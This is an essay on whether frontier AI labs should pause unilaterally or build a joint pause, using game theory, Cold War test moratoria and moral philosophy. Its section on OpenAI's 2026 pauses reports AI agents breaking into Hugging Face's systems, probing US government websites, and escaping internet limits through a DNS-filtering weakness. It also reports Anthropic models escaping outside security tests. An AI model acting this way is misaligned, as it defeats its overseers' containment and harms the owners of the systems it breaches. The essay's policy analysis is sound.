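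A lab following Osgood might announce that, from a certain date, it would wait two weeks before using any new model for research. It would let outsiders confirm this, invite its rivals to do the same, and lengthen the wait if they did. But two of Osgood's rules, keeping a deterrent and inviting the rival to respond, are harder for a company to follow than for a state. A country that cancels a nuclear test still has its existing warheads, while a lab's position depends on the model it builds next. A lab's closest equivalent to a deterrent is its ability to restart quickly. Inviting a rival to respond also carries the same antitrust risk as any conditional offer.

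### What a first step has to cost

The political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) to explain why a small step can be persuasive. A suspicious state cannot tell whether its rival wants mutual restraint or plans to exploit it. A concession is informative if a trustworthy state would make it but an exploitative one would be unwilling to give up that much. A step that sacrifices nothing is therefore unconvincing, since any state would take it, but even a trustworthy state won't risk a step that sacrifices too much.

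For example, suppose a sincere lab values a joint pause at 2 points more than continued racing. An insincere lab wants to trick its rival into stopping and then race ahead, which would gain it 1 point. If the first step sets a lab back 1.5 points and the rival responds by pausing, the sincere lab gains 0.5 points overall and the insincere lab loses 0.5. Only the sincere lab would take the step, so the rival can believe that a lab that takes it is sincere.

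The sincere lab still loses 1.5 points if nobody responds, so it should take the step only if it thinks a response is at least 75% likely. A step that set a lab back 1.1 points would still deter the insincere lab, and the sincere lab would need only a 55% chance of a response to justify taking it.

A sacrifice alone is not always enough to show that a lab is sincere. If the trick were worth 3 points, an insincere lab would be willing to give up more than a sincere one, so it would match any sacrifice the sincere lab was willing to make. The sincere lab would then need a step from which an insincere lab loses more, such as admitting inspectors, since an insincere lab has more to hide.

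### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little by stopping. The United States and Britain kept testing.

A technical meeting did more to start a joint pause. In July and August, scientists from both sides met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to detect secret tests. They agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land and 10 ships could detect explosions as small as about five kilotons, if inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The day after the conference ended, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, if the Soviets also stopped.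 The Soviets tested twice more in the first days of November, but then all three nuclear powers stopped for nearly three years.

The experts had designed a verification system before the pause, but nobody built it. Each side relied on its own instruments, which were good at detecting explosions in the air but much worse with small ones underground. Within months, American scientists reported that underground tests would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow.

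The moratorium lasted while both governments hoped for a treaty, and it failed when relations worsened over Berlin. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, almost without warning, and exploded dozens of bombs in the next few months, including the largest ever built. The Soviets must have been preparing for some time. President John F. Kennedy concluded that the United States should "never … offer again an uninspected moratorium".

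Labs would have an even harder time detecting violations, because a training run does not shake the ground or release radioactive dust. Like the Soviet Union, a lab could also prepare during the pause. It could collect data and improve its methods, then start a very large run the day the pause ended. Inspectors who checked only for large runs would miss these preparations.

Kennedy later took a step that fits Osgood's theory. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Within two months the three powers had signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and underwater. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably check. Kennedy's pledge was only one cause of the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both sides the previous October. But it helped that he had chosen a limit the Soviet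 Union could monitor with equipment it already had.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times, although the United States carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted. He had said the Soviets would resume testing after the first American test of 1987, and they did so that February.

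The verification came almost a year after the pause began. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists had the first one running by July.

The Soviets gave up about a year and a half of testing during the moratorium, and foreign scientists helped monitor it, but the United States still did not join. Ronald Reagan's administration pointed out that the Soviets had completed many tests before stopping, and it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. It also said that the United States needed to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons, an objection that better proof of Soviet sincerity could not have answered. A first step can reassure a rival that wants to stop but is afraid to, though it does little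 to persuade one that would rather continue.

The seismic stations were useful even though the pause failed. They showed that the Soviet Union would allow foreign instruments near its most sensitive sites, and in 1988 the American and Soviet governments measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment. If one lab takes a first step and the others don't follow, it could still produce a tested way to check a later agreement. But monitoring a lab's training might expose the methods it most wants to keep secret, whereas a seismic station records explosions without revealing how the bombs work.

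### The reciprocal cuts of 1991

The clearest success came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from its surface ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded eight days later with comparable cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Together, the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service.

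They did this without a treaty or formal verification, then or later. The exchange worked partly because both leaders already wanted to get rid of the weapons. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of its warheads, and short-range weapons had become less useful as Soviet forces left Eastern Europe. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither would have been in much danger if the other had cheated. American officials later complained that Russia had not completed all its promised cuts, but the United States did not reverse its own.

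Unlike ageing artillery shells, frontier models are their owners' most valuable assets, and a lab that secretly kept training could gain a great deal. Labs could more easily copy the 1991 approach for work they don't much want to do anyway, such as training models with risky methods that offer little commercial advantage.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

Biologists have paused their own research without a government forcing them to. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting animal virus genes into them. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause until about 140 of them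 met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules.

No inspectors checked laboratories before or during the pause. The field was small, most of its members knew one another, and they depended on public grants and journals, so anyone who broke the pause would have struggled to publish the results. The pause also covered only a few experiments, and the letter called for a conference to reconsider it. A biologist who waited a few months might lose credit for a discovery, but the rest of the laboratory's work could go on.

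Frontier labs have far more money at stake, and they can profit from a new method while keeping it secret. They also lack a shared funder that could refuse to pay for forbidden work. But they could copy the narrow scope and the scheduled review. A lab is more likely to agree to postpone one dangerous kind of training until a set date than to stop everything indefinitely.

### OpenAI's two pauses

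OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026, both times because of its own safety problems. The first pause lasted two weeks and followed the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. It had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be skilled enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its own safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

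The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an AI agent working on a search task got around the limits on its internet access. It exploited a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

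OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with tools such as web search. It also decided to abandon the training run in which the agent had escaped and start a new one with more safety measures. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies carried on as normal.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

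OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause was about half over when OpenAI made it public. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and cut off internet access during the training of frontier models. Rivals therefore learned three weeks late that the pause had ended, and a lab that stopped training in early October to match it would have done so alone.

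Outsiders had little way to check any of this, because OpenAI did not announce its agreements with embedded assessors until November. No rival announced a matching pause. OpenAI had made its own safeguards the condition for resuming, so rivals could not have extended the pause and had little reason to respond.

Anthropic had taken some similar measures over the summer, after finding three cases in which its models had escaped from outside companies' security tests. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and suspended non-essential training. Two rivals cut back some training within a few months of each other, but each was responding to its own accidents. This suggests that similar incidents at several labs may do more to slow the field than one lab's example.

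The September pause was still useful to rivals. OpenAI told them how its agent had escaped, so they could look for the same weakness in their own systems. The pause also showed that a leading lab could stop this work for 11 days and remain near the front.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic's steps were more deliberate. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more work on security and alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

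Anthropic continued its other research and kept selling its existing models. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

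The 14-day waiting period applies to each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz reported. In the same essay, Amodei recommended that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency increase it. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he would require by law. The difference reflects how much he thinks a lab can do alone. He said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, which fits Osgood's idea of gradually larger steps. But he did not say that Anthropic would move towards the longer wait if OpenAI adopted 14 days.

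Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic has released a new model, but not whether it has started pretraining one. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, one reader asked whether it was a real pause, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using the time for the next stage of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception that large. METR's staff could give better assurance, because they already work inside Anthropic and could publish the date pretraining starts.

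By 5 December, no rival had announced a similar delay or waiting period. Five days is too short to judge whether any will, and a company might need longer to change its training schedule. OpenAI's call for common limits did not commit it to delaying any of its own work.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and its price may have risen for other reasons. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors will punish any sign of restraint. It also makes the delay a little less convincing as a costly signal, because investors apparently expected it to cost Anthropic little.

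### How much time do these steps buy?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much each step would delay two milestones: an AI system that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the median estimates Lifland reported.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
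|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and run other experiments on the chips reserved for pretraining, so the model Anthropic begins training in January should be better than the one it would have begun in November.

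A waiting period would have more effect because it recurs with every new model and slows the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. The second milestone is probably delayed longer because more rounds of waiting come before it.

The estimates come from a computer model of that feedback loop and depend on several assumptions. For the longer waiting period, the forecasters assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement to a model, however small. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could avoid much of the waiting by improving its models through many small updates. For the 14-day period, the forecasters assumed that Anthropic would keep the rule while AI took over more and more of its research. The rule would hurt Anthropic most during that time, and the company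 has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

All the figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. They matter less if only Anthropic slows down, because a rival could then reach the milestones first.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He is comparing the delay with the gap between labs, whereas the forecast is about when dangerous AI will arrive. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks later than it would have, customers may buy a rival's model in the meantime. The lost sales could be large enough to show that Anthropic is serious, even if the delay barely postpones dangerous AI. But if rivals share the forecasters' view that research has hardly slowed, they may also doubt that Anthropic has given up much.

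The waiting period looks like the better first step on these estimates, because it gains more time than the pretraining delay and other labs can copy it without an agreement. Lifland also values it as practice, since a lab that has tried a 14-day wait will know more about what a 60-day wait would involve.

### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, the former Trump official, made the political case for a lab to act first on its own. Late on 12 September, the day Amodei published his first pacing essay, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they did not, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

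Sacks, like others, argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was not hoping the labs would accept. His test is still fair, for the reason Kydd gave. A company worried about its own models may have a reason to slow down before its competitors do, but a company that wants rules mainly to hold those competitors back has none.

Sacks had dared the labs to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic partly met that challenge eleven weeks later, when it announced a six-week delay with no law in force and no rival doing the same. But the forecasters' estimates suggest that the delay hardly slowed the frontier. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence of its motives, because a company might stop after a security failure simply to protect itself.

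A lab that accepts the challenge will probably get little help from the White House. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. A first step may rebut the charge that a lab is insincere, but it doesn't persuade officials who think slowing down is a mistake.

### Should one lab pause for longer?

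Some people want Anthropic to go much further and stop all work on capabilities for about three months. The company would put its staff and chips into safety research, let outsiders verify the halt, and ask the other labs to join. Supporters think this would show politicians that the company believed its own warnings and put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they favour going slower. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at hacking, and supporters say this got governments' attention in a way that essays had not. They add that less careful labs could not gain a decisive lead in three months.

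Opponents expect a pause by Anthropic alone to fail, and they doubt that it could try twice. If the other labs kept going, everyone would see that a leading company could stop without changing anything. Anthropic might also lose customers, and with them the money to buy computing power for its safety research. Rivals would want to know what had frightened it. Unless Anthropic could show them evidence that their own models were dangerous too, they might conclude that it had made a mistake or had problems they didn't share.

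Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used a numerical example to argue against a lab going first. If a lab thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it leads the field, and a 60% chance if a rival does, it is better off keeping the lead. That is true if nobody follows, but his example leaves out the possibility that somebody will. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, giving up the lead for good would be worthwhile only if it were at least 57% likely to bring one about. A short pause might lose the lab only a quarter of its advantage, leaving a 75% chance of a good outcome if no one joined. The pause would then be worthwhile if it were at least 25% likely to lead to a joint slowdown.

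These figures are illustrative, but they show that the two sides disagree about how likely rivals are to follow and how much better the world would be with this lab in front. If the lab is no more careful than its rivals, it loses nothing on this measure by falling behind, and any real chance of a joint slowdown would justify the pause.

Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in Anthropic racing ahead to spread them. He also points out that Amodei has conceded a company can influence its rivals from second place. This concession weakens the claim that a careful lab must stay in front, although Amodei believes a lab has more influence when it leads.

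The historical cases favour a short, well-defined pause over a long, open-ended one. Rivals followed most readily in 1974 and 1991, when the first side asked for something specific that its rivals could give up without serious loss. Gorbachev's test moratorium lasted a year and a half, and the United States did not join. None of these cases is close enough to AI to settle the matter, but they suggest that extending a lone pause is unlikely to win over a rival that wants to keep going.

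Anthropic could make its steps more persuasive without a much longer pause. It could ask METR to confirm publicly when pretraining begins and whether researchers keep to the 14-day wait. It could also commit to the wait for a fixed period, such as a year, so that rivals would not have to wonder whether it was about to drop the rule. OpenAI could then adopt the same rule for its own reasons, and each company would have an outside report on what the other was doing.

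## Does waiting without building defeat the case for waiting?

Critics often conflate three accusations against a lab that says it would join a coordinated pause but does little to bring one about.

1. The lab is mistaken. A lone pause would work, so it has no need to wait for anyone.
2. The lab is negligent. It may be right not to pause alone, but that does not excuse it from helping to build a joint pause.
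3. The lab is acting in bad faith. A company that wanted a joint pause would have done more, so its offer cannot be sincere.

Each accusation needs different evidence. A sincere lab can still be negligent, for example. If a lab could slow the whole field by stopping tomorrow, it should hardly spend a year negotiating first, so a critic who accuses it of a mistake on these grounds has less reason to accuse it of neglect too. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes fun of a related confusion, in which a supporter keeps describing a pause that includes China and an opponent keeps answering as if the United States would pause alone.

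### Are the labs mistaken about lone pauses?

In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI safety debated unilateral pauses under the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander coined the term for a view he opposes, that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them (definition quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

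Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is that the most safety-minded companies "work out a pause among themselves". Meanwhile, he would rather those companies stayed ahead so they have time to spend on safety when AI becomes most dangerous. Decker (2026) makes an economic version of this argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post that the AI company Mechanize sponsored. He argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, and that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

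Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answers that Alexander's fallback amounts to the same thing as openly racing to dominate. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Any company can tell itself it is the good one and should therefore speed up. This is a reason to distrust the argument for staying ahead, but it doesn't show that one company stopping by itself would slow anyone else.

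The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving comes closer to showing that in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), which describes a lab that stops capabilities research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. He also denies that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

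To prove the labs mistaken, critics would have to show that the chance of rivals following, plus any direct slowing of the field, outweighs what a lab would lose. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are poor evidence either way, because OpenAI stopped to fix its own problems and did not invite anyone to join. No leading lab has tried Irving's version, so the accusation is unproven.

Some critics think a lab should stop whether or not stopping would work. Häggström considers it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. Woodard's *Group-Based Reasons for Action* (2003) defends the more general claim that people sometimes have a reason to play their part in a worthwhile group action even when the others are unwilling. A soldier in a firing squad, for instance, cannot excuse himself by saying that the others would have fired anyway. A lab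 could reply that its participation, unlike the soldier's, makes the outcome better. That is a serious reply if the lab really is more careful than its rivals.

### Can a lab be right to wait and still be negligent?

A critic can accuse the labs of neglect while accepting everything they say about pausing alone. Similarly, a harbour master who has let the lifeboat rot is right not to swim out to a sinking ship, because he would drown without saving anyone, but he is still to blame for the state of the boat.

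The need for coordination does not excuse a lab from working to build a joint pause. A lab that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but it can draft an agreement alone while it continues to train models and serve customers. If a company with 4,000 staff gave 20 of them the job for a year, it would use 0.5% of its labour, whereas a six-week halt would take up more than a tenth of the year.

Building has other drawbacks. Inspectors might leak secrets, talks with rivals carry legal risk, and competitors can learn from a published draft what terms a company would accept. A lab can avoid most of these problems at first by drafting terms without consulting anyone. For a lab that secretly prefers to race, the biggest drawback is that the work might make a joint pause possible, but a lab that wants such a pause would count this as a benefit.

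To prove neglect, a critic has to show that a lab could have taken useful steps by itself, that those steps would have cost little compared with what was at stake, and that the lab did not take them. The critic does not have to show that a pause would have followed, because if a joint pause could prevent a catastrophe, even a small increase in the chance of a pause would be worth paying 20 salaries.

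The labs' excuse also lasts only until they can verify one another's restraint. If no lab has to help make that verification possible, each can extend its own excuse indefinitely by not doing the work.

Failing to prepare would also undermine the plan to race now and pause later. Alexander's second choice requires several companies to stop at about the same time, and he accepts that they might not manage this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it would need one. Companies that had never discussed terms or tested an inspection would struggle to do both in that time.

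### Hobbes on disarming first

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered a similar problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where he imagined people living without a government, each with good reason to fear the rest. In chapter 14, he argues that nobody has to give up his means of defence while others keep theirs, because he would only make himself their prey. He adds that if two people make a bargain and one must act first, that person has no assurance that the other will follow, because words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed.

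Hobbes's first law of nature is that everyone ought to "endeavour peace, as far as he has hope of obtaining it". His second is that people should be willing to disarm when others are willing too. In chapter 15 he explains that these laws always bind people's intentions but do not always require them to act, since acting alone may ruin them. The intention must still be real. Hobbes asks for "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", and he says that anyone who breaks the rules despite having enough security that others will keep them is seeking war.

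On this view, a lab may refuse to stop first, but it has to keep looking for terms on which all the labs could stop. It could try to escape that duty by calling a joint pause hopeless. "Zero chance there will be a slowdown," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, and Amodei has called a pause infeasible. If they are right, Hobbes would not require anyone to seek one. But the lab would then lose the coordination reply too. It could not defend carrying on by saying it is willing to join a pause it thinks impossible, so it would have to defend racing on its merits.

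Hobbes's view of enforcement gives more support to labs that want the government involved. He thought that promises between fearful people are unreliable without a common power to enforce them. But in his account, people create that power by agreeing with one another, so they cannot simply wait for it.

Hobbes's excuse for not going first is also weaker for a company than for a person. People in his state of nature may die if they disarm alone, while a lab that pauses alone risks its revenue and competitive position. The danger is comparable only if a rival lab's victory would threaten everyone.

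### Rawls on duties that cost little

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls drew on Sen's distinction between isolation and assurance. He observed that people who all want to do their share may hold back if they doubt that others will do theirs. A public system of penalties can be useful even among honest people, because it lets them rely on each other.

Rawls also argued that everyone has a natural duty to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". This duty does not depend on having promised anything. Together, the two ideas support the accusation of neglect. Pausing alone may be too great a sacrifice to demand of a lab, but designing a system of checks is a far smaller one, and those checks would make a joint pause possible.

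A lab could object that a joint pause would not be just, because it might delay new medicines or protect the leading companies from competition. Rawls was also writing about the main institutions of a society, so the duty he describes does not automatically cover an agreement between companies. But Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing, and OpenAI has called for common limits. Companies that say such things have largely accepted that the arrangement is worth having, and they can dispute only its burdens and terms. Zuckerberg has not accepted this, so the argument has less force against Meta.

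### Duties to form a group that can act

No single lab can pause the industry, and the labs have no joint organisation with the power to do it. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but someone may still have failed in a duty to help create such an organisation. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that when only an organised group could do something good and no such group exists, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming one. On her account, the group then acquires the duty to act.

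Suppose a swimmer is drowning and it takes four strangers to launch the only boat on the beach. None of them has a duty to launch it alone, but each should call to the others and take hold of the boat. According to a review of Collins's later book, *Group Duties*, members of an unorganised group have to respond to one another as well as to the emergency. For labs, this would mean answering rivals' proposals as well as studying the dangers of AI. Labs are also better placed than the strangers, because most already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could ask it to draft terms.

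A lab cannot excuse its own idleness by pointing to equally idle rivals. In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), Robert Goodin argues that other people's unwillingness excuses only those who are genuinely willing to do their own part, so people who are all unwilling cannot excuse one another.

*Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) explains what genuine willingness requires. Aas imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who could remove him only by acting together. The emperor's surveillance keeps them from making a plan, and a guard who struck alone would suffer horribly for nothing. Aas thinks no guard has to strike first, but each must be ready to join in if he becomes sure enough of the others. In a second version, some of the guards would lose their nerve once an attempt began. Aas blames those guards, even though they had reason to doubt they would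 get help.

A guard can be ready just by resolving to act, but a lab has to prepare. It needs to know which training jobs it would stop, who would give the order, how it would pay its bills and how outsiders could confirm that it had stopped. Anthropic once committed to some of this in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training.

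Labs can also organise far more easily than the guards could. Antitrust law makes some conversations between them risky, but any lab can publish a draft or propose a plan to officials.

Aas reports Goodin's argument that people who each say "I will if you will" may not act, even if they all mean it. Each may also have to be willing to act on the others' conditional promises. A joint trigger would meet this requirement, but most of the labs' current offers do not.

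### A rule from contract law

Under the prevention doctrine in contract law, a party who wrongly keeps a condition from being met cannot use the unmet condition as an excuse for not performing. In *Mackay v Dick* (1881), a buyer had agreed to pay for a digging machine if it passed a test on his property. He did not provide proper conditions for the test, and the House of Lords held that he had to pay. Similarly, a buyer whose agreement to purchase a house depends on getting a mortgage usually cannot withdraw for lack of one if he never applied.

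A lab that will pause only when verification exists but does nothing to create it resembles this house buyer. But the labs have no contract with one another or with the public, and Anthropic wrote only that it "expect[ed]" to join a pause. The buyer can also apply for a mortgage by himself, while verification needs several companies and perhaps governments, so a lab could try hard to create it and still fail.

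The doctrine also normally applies to someone who obstructs a condition or breaks a duty to cooperate, not to everyone who fails to help. The house buyer is at fault because his contract required him, expressly or by implication, to try. A critic of the labs has to find that duty elsewhere, such as in the arguments of Hobbes, Rawls or Collins.

The remedy does not carry over either. A court can treat a missing condition as fulfilled and order the buyer to pay. Treating verification as though it existed would mean telling a lab to pause while its rivals carried on unchecked, and the pause might achieve little. The rule supports the more modest conclusion that a lab cannot fairly cite the lack of verification in its own defence to the extent that the lack is its own fault.

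### How the labs could defend their efforts

The labs could say that governments should design the rules, since AI affects everyone and companies have no authority to bind one another or negotiate with China. This is a good argument for governments making the final decision, but officials know little about how each lab divides its computing power, so they need the labs' help with a first draft.

The defence is strongest for Anthropic, whose chief executive has published an outline for legislation, and for Google DeepMind, whose chief executive proposed a standards body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before the September essays. However, the body would test models before release, and a lab could pass every test without slowing its research. Meta and SpaceXAI have made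 no prominent proposal of this kind, so they can hardly claim to be waiting for officials to act on one.

Another defence is that parties with a stake in a pause are poorly placed to design it, and critics of the labs agree. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could lock in their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but noted that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, would also rather let the government block dangerous models than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

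This is a reason to keep the labs from approving their own rules. It is a weaker reason for them not to draft any, because opponents can look for self-serving clauses only once there is a draft. The labs could also pay outsiders to write the draft and give up control over the result. That would not satisfy everyone, since Olson reports that sceptics already object to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The labs could answer part of this objection by funding several groups, including some of their critics. A company that lobbies on other AI laws also cannot consistently claim that a conflict of interest prevents it from helping to draft these rules.

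Amodei's September essay suggests a third defence, that a pause had little use until models were capable enough to study. He compares slowing down in 2023 to investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", but calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He may be right about the timing of a pause, but preparation has to start earlier. Security features for chips take years to design and install, so a company that expected to need them in 2026 had reason to start work on them by 2023.

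Not every lab can use the timing defence. Musk signed the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, so he cannot easily argue that a pause would have been useless then. OpenAI's researchers had been publishing on cooperation between labs since 2019. And by Amodei's own account, this reason for waiting no longer applies.

The labs could also say that they have only just begun in earnest. Anthropic made its conditional offer on 4 June 2026, and six months is a short time to set up a new institution. Felstead warned in June that building a lawful way for labs to coordinate would take time. But writing a draft takes less time than setting up an institution. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War took less than two months to agree on the outline of a system for detecting nuclear tests. This defence works best for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have since admitted evaluators and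 published figures that a pause agreement could use. It will become less convincing if they still have no draft a year after the offer. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have done less recently to support such a defence.

Finally, the labs may be negotiating in private and may already have a draft that outsiders have not seen. But private talks can reassure only the companies that take part, and they may add to the legal risk.

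Private talks also do not stop a lab from disclosing its headcount or timetable. When Scientific American asked Anthropic in June how a brake on AI development would work, the company did not respond. The reported talks involve Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so Meta and SpaceXAI have the weakest grounds for citing private talks as a defence.

### Does inaction show bad faith?

Some critics think the labs never meant their offers. Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's June statement, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and only then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. Amodei denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.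 CA23 grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

To infer bad faith from inaction, a critic has to show that a sincere lab would probably have acted. Suppose an observer starts out thinking a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. The observer gives a sincere lab a 40% chance of having published draft terms by now, because lawyers or private talks might have held it back, and an insincere lab a 5% chance. If no draft has appeared, the probability that the lab is sincere falls from 50% to about 39%. If the observer instead gives a sincere lab an 80% chance of having published, the probability falls to about 17%.

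So the strength of the evidence depends on how good the lab's excuses are. On the 40% assumption, a published draft would be much more informative than silence, because it would raise the probability that the lab is sincere to about 89%.

Inaction also has innocent explanations. A company may want a joint pause but be badly organised, or doubt that its rivals would ever agree. Its safety researchers may be sincere while the executives who control its budget care more about other things. Some of the labs' conduct has also been costly. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI was delaying its stock-market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, though it may have had other reasons for the delay. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but not always.

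Bad faith is much harder to prove than neglect, because proving it requires evidence of motive. Accusing a lab of neglect is also more useful, because the lab can respond by starting the neglected work.

### Signs that a lab is building

A lab building a joint pause should do things that a lab only waiting for one would find pointless or burdensome. The table pairs each of these actions with a less demanding substitute.

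| Subject | What a lab that is building would do | What a lab that is waiting could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Publish a draft with a numerical limit, a start date, named parties and a way to settle disputes | Publish principles |
| Resources | Name a budget and a team that works only on a joint pause | Point to its total spending on safety |
| Promises | Offer to sign a joint trigger that expires on a set date | Repeat that it would pause if others did |
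| Inspection | Let an evaluator tell a rival whether it has kept a rule | Let evaluators report only on its own risks |
| Law | Ask the Justice Department about a specific plan | Cite antitrust law as a reason for delay |
| Rivals' proposals | Send back an amended text | List the faults |

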